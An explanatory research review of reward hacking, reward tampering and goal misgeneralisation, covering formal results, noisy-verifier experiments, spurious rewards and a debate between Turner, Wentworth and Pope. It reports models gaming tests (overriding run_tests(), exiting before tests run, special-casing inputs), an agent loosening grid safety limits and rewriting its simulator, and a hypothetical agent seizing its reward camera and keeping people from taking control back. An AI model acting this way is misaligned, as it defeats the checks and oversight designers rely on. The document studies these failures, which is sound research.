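An unhackable proxy, as defined earlier, would avoid the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show how rarely one exists in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which is the paper that definition comes from, under its other title.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a set of rooms above one that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring fine distinctions in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts each as 1 ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

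The robot has only eight policies. If policies can also choose at random, with any probabilities, almost no proxies are unhackable. The main theorem is that, on the set of all such policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. The reason is that expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Small changes to a policy can shift those frequencies in any direction, so unless one of these exceptions holds, some small change will raise expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. The same holds when the comparison covers only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy.

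The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It also does not show how much true reward the policy loses, or whether any training run would move between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

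A definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) fits the reward-maximising policy better. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Harmless disagreements between the proxy and true reward don't make the proxy hackable under the 2024 definition.

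Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, find conditions under which the answer is always yes. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, but the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

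Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. Shifting resources towards the proxy helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are at zero (assuming they can't go lower), where the total is about 14.1. The designers end up with less than they started with, even though they value everything the proxy rewards.

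The loss in this example is modest because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. For losses to be arbitrarily large, the theorem requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, that trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, and that the system fully optimises the proxy. Diminishing returns on every attribute would help to ensure the second condition. The argument doesn't apply to a neglected attribute that doesn't compete with the rewarded ones.

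### Testing the reward function first

Designers can test a learned reward model on fresh examples before training a policy with it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies how far a low error on such a test protects against a bad policy. It measures failure by *regret*, here the gap between the true reward of the resulting policy and the best true reward available. A reward model can have a low average error on its data and still lead to high regret, mainly because optimisation moves the policy away from the data. The paper proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that no fixed level of error is safe for every distribution of test data.

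The three-option task shows how both halves can be true. Suppose the overwritten score file appears once in a million test examples, and the reward model is accurate on everything else. Its error of 10 on that option adds only 0.00001 to its average error, yet the policy that maximises reward picks that option and gets none of the reward the designers intended. For the reward model to rate the score file at least as high as the correct program, its errors on the two must total at least 1. This adds least to the average error when the whole error is on the rare option, where it adds one in a million. Any average test error below that guarantees the right choice. If the score file appears only once in a billion examples, the same test error no longer guarantees the right choice.

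In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead ask how much information a safe reward function must contain. They illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software of a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. To earn more reward, the agent does two things that a random or idle agent would not do. It loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which make up most outages, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

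Their model assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the policy with the highest given reward. The number of bits that designers must supply about what they want is then at least

(1/p) × D,

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, taken for the most attainable outcome and averaged over possible environments. D is a KL divergence that grows as outcomes above the safety threshold become rarer among those an agent would reach by optimising an unrelated objective. Intuitively, designers have to identify safe outcomes, and enough of them that at least one will be attainable.

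Whether the bound is alarming depends on the values assumed. With p at one in a million, a safety threshold of 0.5 and an unrelated objective that yields about 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that designers would need millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays very large, but the theory still doesn't cover how a learned reward model generalises.

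### Intervening in the reward itself

The largest reward error within a policy's reach may lie in the machinery that delivers the reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably exploit that error. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the number the box displays or on the number the camera sees. The agent can easily test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Once it learns that the camera's reading determines its reward, it has a reason to control the camera and to keep people from taking that control away.

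The argument assumes that the agent thinks of both hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in preference for the intended hypothesis, and can run the experiment without losing much reward. It also assumes that the agent has a rich enough set of actions to make the intervention possible and can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it. Its most basic assumption is that the agent plans in order to get reward.

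Turner rejects that assumption for the reasons he gave with the rubbish-collecting robot, so he considers reward tampering relatively unlikely. He also disputes the claim that the network has no built-in preference. He argues that a pretrained network has a concept of diamonds before anyone rewards it for approaching them but has never observed the process that assigns the rewards, so early training should teach it to base its decisions on diamonds. This objection is plausible for the start of training, but less so if the network was trained on text about how developers reward systems like it.

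Skalse and colleagues treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking and note that the boundary is imprecise. In principle, a reward function could penalise tampering if the description of the situation included the tampering's effects. Overwriting the score file would then be another bad option for the grader to recognise, and the question would again be whether a grader can recognise them all.

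### The evaluation-child and the value-child

Turner thinks that no grader can do so against a capable enough opponent, and he explains why with a parable about a mother whose son misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well (the evaluation-child). In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well (the value-child). At first the two boys act alike. But the evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he notices its quirks. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that put him near the teacher get slightly better marks. Eventually he finds that a peculiar pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, makes the model return a score of ten million, when it used to return eight or nine. The value-child has no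 reason to make the scribbles, because they aren't hard work.

The evaluation-child doesn't need to tamper with anything. He may never speak to his mother, since the grader he exploits can be a calculation in his own head. Improving the mother's judgement only gives him a harder puzzle. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner puts 95 per cent confidence on the claim that objectives of this kind have inputs that score highly for reasons unrelated to what the designers wanted to grade. He argues that the number of possible inputs is exponentially large, the agent searching them is superintelligent, and real tasks have no crisp definition of success. (Checking a formal proof does have one, so his argument leaves room for robust grading there.)

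He adds that people have failed to specify a safe objective even for seemingly trivial jobs like duplicating a strawberry and doing nothing else. If the trouble came from the complexity of human values, simple goals should be easier to grade, but they apparently aren't. He concludes that designers shouldn't build agents that need robust grading. An agent meant to make diamonds should care about diamonds, and high evaluations would follow as a side effect.

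Designers could instead try to improve the grader as fast as the agent improves, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. His reply is persuasive when the grader is a human facing a much cleverer agent. It is less decisive when the agent is only slightly ahead and the designers can inspect its work, but his claim is about agents that keep getting more capable.

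### Whether learned values can be over-optimised too

The value-child avoids this problem only if his values are the ones his mother wanted. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that the people or programs that label training episodes make systematic mistakes, and that a network can learn any simple pattern in these mistakes without understanding the whole labelling process. Turner calls the parts of an agent's learned values *shards*, which are influences on its decisions that become active in particular contexts. Wentworth expects shards that exploit the labelling mistakes to receive more reinforcement than the intended ones.

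Turner and Quintin Pope expect training to produce many shards, each with a slightly different idea of what a diamond is, which might make any one mistake less serious. Wentworth answered that if every shard is an imperfect proxy, some action will probably satisfy them all without producing what people want. Circumstances that make one proxy fail are likely to make similar ones fail too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly thinks that an agent that had picked up fragments correlated with diamonds would, on reflection, settle on goals whose best outcome contains something other than diamonds.

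Turner replies that an agent's values guide its search for plans but aren't the objective that the search maximises. He imagines an agent whose internal diamond detector has a flaw: it responds very strongly to plans for arranging bacteria into certain diamond shapes on one particular day of the year. A reward-maximising agent that exploits its grader would favour such a plan. An agent that values diamonds predicts that the plan would yield bacteria and no diamonds, so it doesn't pursue it. If the agent can think about its own thinking, it will also avoid trains of thought that would exploit flaws in its values, because they would lead to fewer diamonds.

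This answers the claim that any flaw in a learned value is fatal, but only if the agent has another, accurate way to tell bacteria from diamonds. If the agent uses the same flawed concept to predict the outcome and to rate it, it can't detect that the plan is a mistake. Wentworth's point about proxies failing together applies most strongly in this case. Turner acknowledges that he hasn't worked out what rule an agent could use to decide which high-scoring plans to leave unexamined.

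The amount of search also matters. Turner observes that he may pick the wrong one of three research projects when he is in a bad mood, but he doesn't expect the error to kill him. Another participant in the exchange doubted that systems could get far beyond imitating people without a more powerful form of search, and noted that the known candidates resemble planners that maximise a score. If an agent that values diamonds has to generate a million designs and keep the one it rates highest, it faces the bottom row of the table above, even though it isn't trying to fool anyone.

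## Random, systematic and uninformative errors in the rewards given

A policy can learn from errors in the rewards it receives even if it isn't looking for them. Some errors only slow training, while others teach the policy to do the wrong thing, and designers can't tell which kind they have by counting them.

Suppose a grader gives each answer a 1 or a 0. It passes wrong answers with probability a (the *false-positive rate*) and fails right answers with probability b (the *false-negative rate*). If the rates are the same for all answers, a right answer gets 1 − b on average and a wrong one gets a, so the average gap between them is

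(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. With both error rates at 0.1, the gap is 0.8, so right answers still receive more reward on average, and the average update still points in the intended direction. When a + b = 1, the rewards carry no information about whether an answer is right, and when a + b is greater than 1, wrong answers receive more reward on average.

The two kinds of error count equally in the formula, but their effect depends on how often the policy is right. The usual form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, so errors that make the rewards more variable weaken the pull towards right answers. The table shows how much of that pull remains in a large group, compared with error-free rewards.

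| Share of attempts that are right | If 10% of right answers fail | If 10% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 29% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 29% | 95% |

When the policy is rarely right, a 10 per cent false-positive rate means that most passes go to wrong answers. In the top row, only about one pass in eleven goes to a right answer. False positives therefore do more damage on hard problems, while false negatives do more damage once the policy has mostly learned the task.

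### Errors that follow a pattern

Now suppose that every wrong answer with a particular feature passes. In a coding task, the feature might be a command that ends the program before the tests run. If other wrong answers still pass 10 per cent of the time and right answers still fail 10 per cent of the time, wrong answers with the feature earn an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for right answers.

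An audit of the grader could easily miss this, because if 1 per cent of wrong answers have the feature, the overall false-positive rate rises only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. But suppose the policy starts out right half the time, and each update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by the exponential of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. (This is exact natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 1.) The share of right answers rises to about 98 per cent after 7 updates, then falls to 50 per cent after 46 and below 1 per cent after 100, while the average given reward rises throughout.

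A feature can also spread through training even if it never earns more reward than correctness does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which language-model judges wrongly passed 35 to 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that began by promising to solve the problem step by step. Suppose a judge passes 5 per cent of wrong answers without such an opening, 65 per cent with it, and 90 per cent of right answers either way. The opening makes wrong answers more likely to pass and never makes right answers less likely to, so training makes it more common. Once every answer has it, the same judge's pass rates for right and wrong answers differ by only 25 percentage points, down from 85.

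The best-known example of a systematic error comes from a 2017 study in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's judgements of short video clips. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The evaluators presumably made some random mistakes too, but this mistake came from the position of the camera, so they rewarded the same movement every time.

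### The dispute over Turner's diamond story

Turner's story about training an AI to value diamonds led to a long argument about such errors. In the story, designers reward a pretrained network for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or other shiny white objects, between 50 and 1,000 times. Turner expects the network to base its decisions on the diamond concept it already has, since few other simple concepts separate the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones.

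If someone accidentally rewards the agent while it is wandering, Turner expects the update to weakly reinforce an unintended habit, such as turning round near walls. He considers this acceptable as long as it doesn't happen too often. More generally, he expects the strength of the intended value to vary smoothly with the accuracy of the rewards, except perhaps when the value is very weak.

Wentworth called the reliance on accurate labels a fatal flaw. He first argued that the AI would learn the labelling process, because that process predicts reward even where the diamond concept fails. Pope replied that networks rarely infer the distant cause of their feedback and tend to memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead. He pointed out that even neuroscientists don't usually end up pursuing activity in their own reward circuits. Wentworth partly accepted this and moved to the weaker claim described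 earlier, that a simple pattern in the labelling mistakes is enough, with the robot hand as an example.

Pope agreed that something like this happens but, given many slightly different values, expected it to appear as a preference for certain kinds of diamond. If labellers think of diamonds mainly as jewellery, for instance, the agent may prefer cut and polished stones to rough slabs. Turner supposed that people reward 99 per cent of approaches to cut gems and 90 per cent of approaches to uncut ones, and asked what would go wrong beyond the agent steering somewhat more strongly towards cut gems.

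Wentworth answered that these are false negatives, which are generally not very dangerous. He worried about rewards for things people don't want, such as a convincing fake diamond. The network probably has a concept that covers both real diamonds and good fakes, since people use both in similar jewellery. Rewarding a fake strengthens this concept relative to the concept of a real diamond, and the stronger concept will determine the network's behaviour when the two later lead to different actions.

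The arithmetic supports Wentworth on the example of the fake. "Approach diamonds" and "approach whatever looks like a diamond" lead to different actions only when a fake is present. If one episode in 1,000 contains a fake that fools the labeller, and the labeller makes no other mistakes, the labels are 99.9 per cent accurate, but the reward favours the wrong rule in every episode where the two differ.

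Catching some of the fakes helps only if the policy can't tell which ones the labellers will catch. Suppose they catch 60 per cent, and approaching a fake earns 1 if they miss it and −1 if they catch it. The average reward for approaching a fake is then −0.2, so the policy learns to avoid fakes. But if the labellers catch only the cloudy ones, the policy can learn to approach everything except cloudy stones.

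Turner replied that many other rewards would come from tasks like text adventures, where the agent collects diamonds it never sees. These rewards would strengthen the diamond concept but not the look-alike concept. This is a reasonable answer if such tasks are common enough, though it makes the outcome depend on the mix of tasks as well as on the labels.

Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about how quickly a pattern of errors takes over. Wentworth expected a concept's influence to grow exponentially with how well it predicts the rewards, so a few mislabelled episodes could matter a lot. Turner thought the effect might be proportional to the share of errors. Wentworth later said the exponential rate was neither obvious nor essential to his argument. In the example where a feature takes over after 46 updates, growth is exponential because of the update rule chosen, and ordinary softmax policy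 gradient is slower.

Another participant thought the outcome could depend on what the agent learns first. An agent that already values diamonds and understands its training might deliberately avoid exploiting the labelling mistakes, because exploiting them would change its values. Wentworth expected an agent to learn the mistakes long before it could do this. Someone else expected the opposite order, because modelling its own behaviour helps an agent predict what it will observe, while it has little information about how people assign the labels.

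### Training with imperfect verifiers

A *verifier* is a program or model that checks whether an answer is right. Verifiers that follow fixed rules mainly make false negatives, such as rejecting a right answer because it is in an unexpected but equivalent form. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 38 per cent of the responses that such a verifier marked wrong were actually right. This is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't the rate b. If the verifier rejected half of all responses and wrongly accepted none, b would be about 0.28.

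To study random errors, Cai and colleagues trained small language models on maths problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. They tested two corrections. The first replaces each given reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b).

A pass then counts as about 1.29 and a fail as about −0.14, which average to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The second correction uses only b, multiplying the update from each passing answer by b and the update from each failing answer by b − 1. On average, right answers then contribute nothing, and the policy becomes less likely to give wrong ones. Both corrections brought performance close to the level achieved with error-free rewards.

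Cai and colleagues note that GRPO's usual scaling would cancel the first correction, so their corrected runs skip that scaling. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in scaling.

They also made the errors depend on the format of the answer. Right answers failed 5 per cent of the time in some formats and 45 per cent in others, while wrong answers passed 20 per cent of the time in every format. Uncorrected training on these rewards lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six maths benchmarks from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. Right answers still passed more often than wrong ones in every format, so the simple arithmetic predicts slow learning and doesn't explain the decline. Runs with the corrections reached 31.2 and 31.9 per cent, so the rewards contained enough information to learn from. The cause of the decline is unclear, and the result comes from a single small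 model.

Real verifiers can also do harm. Cai and colleagues trained four models with rewards taken directly from a language-model judge, and all four had lower average scores than when they were trained with rewards from a rule-based checker. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 12.6 per cent before training, 8.7 per cent after training with the judge and 15.9 per cent after training with the checker.

Having a language model recheck the answers that the checker rejected, in order to reduce false negatives, lowered the average score on three of the four models, perhaps because the rechecks accepted some wrong answers. The best results on all four came from using the rechecks only to estimate b and then applying the second correction.

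*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives lowered the final training score more than false negatives did in agents that got their rewards from vision-language models. The study used environments with sparse rewards, so this result fits the top row of the table above, although the table assumes GRPO's scaling.

### When random rewards seem to work

If a grader tosses a coin, a and b are both 0.5 and the gap is zero, so training on its rewards should accomplish nothing on average. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that such training greatly improved the maths scores of one family of models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before training, the model had scored 49.4 per cent on this test.

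| Answers that get a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

To reward wrong answers, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Right answers got no reward, so the gap was negative. They suggest that many of these wrong answers were close to correct, and that the model had to do some correct reasoning to reach them.

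Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the performance of Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its working but can't run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers, and got 60.9 per cent of those right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the increase in code alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain.

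They also tested the habit of reasoning in code by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 28.6 points. When they rewarded boxed answers only in responses that contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. Rewarding particular wrong answers still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

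Random rewards carry no information about Python, so something else must favour it. The proposed cause is *clipping*, a limit on how far an update can raise the probability of each fragment of text. With a limit of 20 per cent, a fragment with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Shao and colleagues argue that this makes random updates favour whatever the model already does often. Without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues adopt clipping as the explanation and add that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

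Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model's outputs more predictable, but this doesn't reliably improve them. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may not be specific to Qwen.

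Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. According to Chen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found substantial contamination from MATH-500 in Qwen's training data, and suggested that random rewards mostly reinforce memorised solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines this possibility with random rewards and with inverted ones, which give 1 to every incorrect answer and 0 to every correct one. Some of Shao and colleagues' results support this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 maths competition. But on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

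*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that it holds responsible for a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. For these tests, however, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes the paper's conclusion, since a model could also start getting a question right because it reasons better.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores, comparing them with official and standardised results for the same models. A model that scores too low before training will seem to improve even if training only teaches it to answer in the expected way. This is a serious concern here because Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could considerably raise Qwen's score before training.

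These objections make it doubtful that random rewards teach any mathematics. They also make a rising benchmark score weak evidence that the rewards were right. For this reason, the conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with random or wrong rewards as a control.

The same process can strengthen or preserve a bad habit. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but only 21 per cent of those answers were right, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Rewards for boxed answers or for wrong answers made the model worse. When Shao and colleagues restricted these rewards to answers without Python, the model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

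### Accurate rewards that barely vary

Training can be slow even when a reward model ranks every answer correctly. Suppose the model gives right programs 0.51 and wrong ones 0.50, when the designers want 1 and 0. The gap is 0.01, compared with an average gap of 0.8 for the noisy grader with both error rates at 0.1. Under ordinary policy gradient, the average update towards right programs is 80 times as large with the noisy grader.

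Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If a reward model's scores vary little across the initial policy's outputs, both the given reward and the true reward rise slowly under policy gradient. A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily a better teacher, because accuracy depends on how the model ranks outputs, while variance depends on how far apart it scores them.

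Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that makes fine distinctions among good programs may give almost the same low score to everything a weak policy writes. Razin and colleagues therefore criticise benchmarks that rate reward models only on accuracy, or without considering the language model they will train.

GRPO's scaling solves the problem in the simple example because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the 0.01 gap, but it also enlarges irrelevant differences. If the scores also vary with program length, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap between right and wrong programs is only a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the variation in reward comes from length.

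Scaling can't help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If the policy passes a set of tests once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts has about a 0.08 per cent chance of containing a pass. Nearly every group therefore produces no update, even if the tests are perfectly accurate. Giving partial credit for each test passed would provide more signal, but it would also reward a program that hardcodes the answers to a few of them.

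### Which errors a policy can learn from

An error's frequency is a poor guide to its harm. Suppose the server that runs the median task's tests crashes on 10 per cent of submissions and gives them 0, while one program in 10,000 exits early and passes because nobody checks that the tests ran. The crashes are 1,000 times as common, but they affect right and wrong programs alike and only reduce the gap between their average rewards to 0.9. The missing check rewards exiting early every time. How often programs exit early matters mainly at the start of training, when it affects whether the policy samples the trick at all.

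An error also has to follow a pattern that the policy can represent. In the experiment on answer formats, Cai and colleagues used a hash of the problem and the answer to decide which verdicts to flip. A hash turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The same answer to the same problem would therefore always get the same verdict, but the policy has no practical way to predict which new wrong answers will pass. Apart from the effect of format, the errors are effectively random for the policy.

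A test with a wrong expected value is easier to learn, since the model can memorise the special case if it sees the problem often enough, but this earns reward on only one problem. Exiting early takes one line of code and earns reward on every problem that lacks a check against it.

Some policies can represent a pattern more easily than others. A network without a concept of cloudiness can't learn that labellers catch only the cloudy fakes, so for that network their mistakes are random. A more capable network may learn the pattern from the same labels. Labelling errors that did little harm to one model can therefore mislead its successor, even if the labellers are no less accurate.

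## How rewarded behaviour generalises beyond the rewarded episodes

A reward belongs to one episode, but the update that follows changes parameters that the network uses in every other episode. Suppose an update uses a single episode τ and a small learning rate η. To a first approximation, the log-probability of any other episode τ′ changes by

Δ log π(τ′) ≈ η G(τ) ∇log π(τ) · ∇log π(τ′).

The reward only scales the change. The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that make τ more likely also make τ′ more likely, and it depends on the network and its earlier training. The same reward for the same program can therefore change two networks' behaviour in different ways. When the dot product is near zero, even a badly wrong reward barely changes the probability of τ′, but when it is large, a correct reward can make an unwanted episode much more likely.

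*Steering RL Training* describes training Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems, using GRPO with a reward for correct solutions. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining one with the same name in its answer. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of attempts. In every training run, the model found the flaw, usually within 80 to 100 steps.

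A policy that had only memorised the name run_tests would have earned just as much reward in training. But the later evaluation drew the checking function's name from a list of ten similar ones, and the model still got wrong programs accepted in about 79 per cent of attempts, so it had learned something closer to replacing whatever function does the checking.

### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

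A policy can also generalise wrongly from a reward function that has no errors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

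*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained on video game levels where it was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end. The training rewards therefore fitted "go to the coin" and "go right" equally well. When the coin was moved, the agent often ran past it, although it could easily have collected the reward. A policy that pursued reward and had learned where it came from would not do this. The paper uses the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but gets low reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one the designers rewarded.

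A simple model suggests how a network might settle on one of the two rules. Suppose the agent adds up two cues, the direction of the coin and the direction of the level's end, and the second produces a signal three times as strong inside the network. If both weights start at zero, training changes each in proportion to the strength of its signal. The end of the level therefore gets three times the weight on a signal three times as strong, which gives it nine times the influence, so the agent still goes right when the coin is to its left.

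The training levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but at first the coin was always at the end. Placing it randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, because in those levels going to the coin and going to the end can earn different rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

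In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, they chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Following colour or following shape would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for colour came from the network. In a third game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

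These agents learned from pixels, without the concepts that a language model acquires from text. The experiments show that correct rewards can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but we can't infer from them how often a pretrained model would learn the wrong goal.

### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

The CoinRun agent failed on levels unlike those it had trained on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) shows that correct labels can produce a bad result even when the training and test problems come from the same distribution.

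GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with tests, one of which had a wrong expected value. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing that input. A *system prompt*, an instruction that comes before the user's message, told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, 28 per cent of its answers were hacks.

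The experimenters then sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language-model judge to select answers that weren't hacks. They filtered out any remaining hacks and inspected the data by hand, which caught two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by a program that wasn't a hack. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples once with the original system prompt and once without it.

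The model hacked less than before training when the prompt was kept, but significantly more when it was removed, even though every training example ended in an honest program.

The reasoning in the examples suggests why. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 per cent, and pointed out that one test was wrong in 20 per cent. In one trace, it considered adding a conditional to work around the wrong expected values, then decided to write the correct logic first.

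The effect of changing the prompt also follows from the arithmetic of the update. Write x for the prompt that generated an answer y, and x′ for the prompt in the training example. Without a filter, the average update is

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x′).

If the two prompts are the same, this sum is zero, for the same reason that a constant reward has no average effect. If x′ lacks the instruction, the update makes the model's behaviour without the instruction more like its behaviour with the instruction. The filter removes hacked programs but leaves other effects of the instruction, such as more frequent reasoning about tests.

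Suppose that, without the instruction, a model discusses the tests in 5 per cent of its attempts, hacks in 40 per cent of those, and never hacks otherwise, so its hacking rate is 2 per cent. Training on the filtered examples might raise the share of attempts that discuss the tests to 50 per cent and halve the chance that such an attempt ends in a hack. The hacking rate would then rise to 10 per cent. But if the model had discussed the tests in 90 per cent of its attempts before training, its hacking rate would have started at 36 per cent, and training that brought the share to 50 per cent and halved the chance of a hack would have lowered the rate to 10 per cent.

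Results from other models fit this pattern. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. These results are also evidence against a purely *subliminal* effect, in which a model picks up a trait through hidden signals in another model's outputs, because such an effect should mostly disappear when the two models are different.

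A commenter proposed that the filter itself might explain the result. If it discards problems the model tends to hack, the remaining examples might associate talk of hacking with problems the model wouldn't hack. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely, because even a model that hacked a problem 90 per cent of the time would produce at least one honest answer among the ten about 65 per cent of the time.

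Other commenters asked for a run on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. Without it, the role of the reasoning remains an inference. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, the experiment also changed the prompt between generating an answer and training on it. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They are more worried that some other part of training could make a model reason about hacking more often, and that a perfect hack detector wouldn't prevent the consequences.

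### Whether the result was already expected

Turner had suggested that perfect labels might still cause trouble. He counted the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He wrote that most people before 2022 had thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick.

Oliver Daniels objected that researchers had long discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, sometimes under the name "goal misgeneralisation". Another participant saw a difference, because in those accounts the wrong goal helps the policy earn reward, while reasoning about hacks did not contribute to these honest answers. A third thought that anyone who considered how policy gradients work could have predicted the result, but credited Turner and his co-author Pope with explaining this to people working on AI safety.

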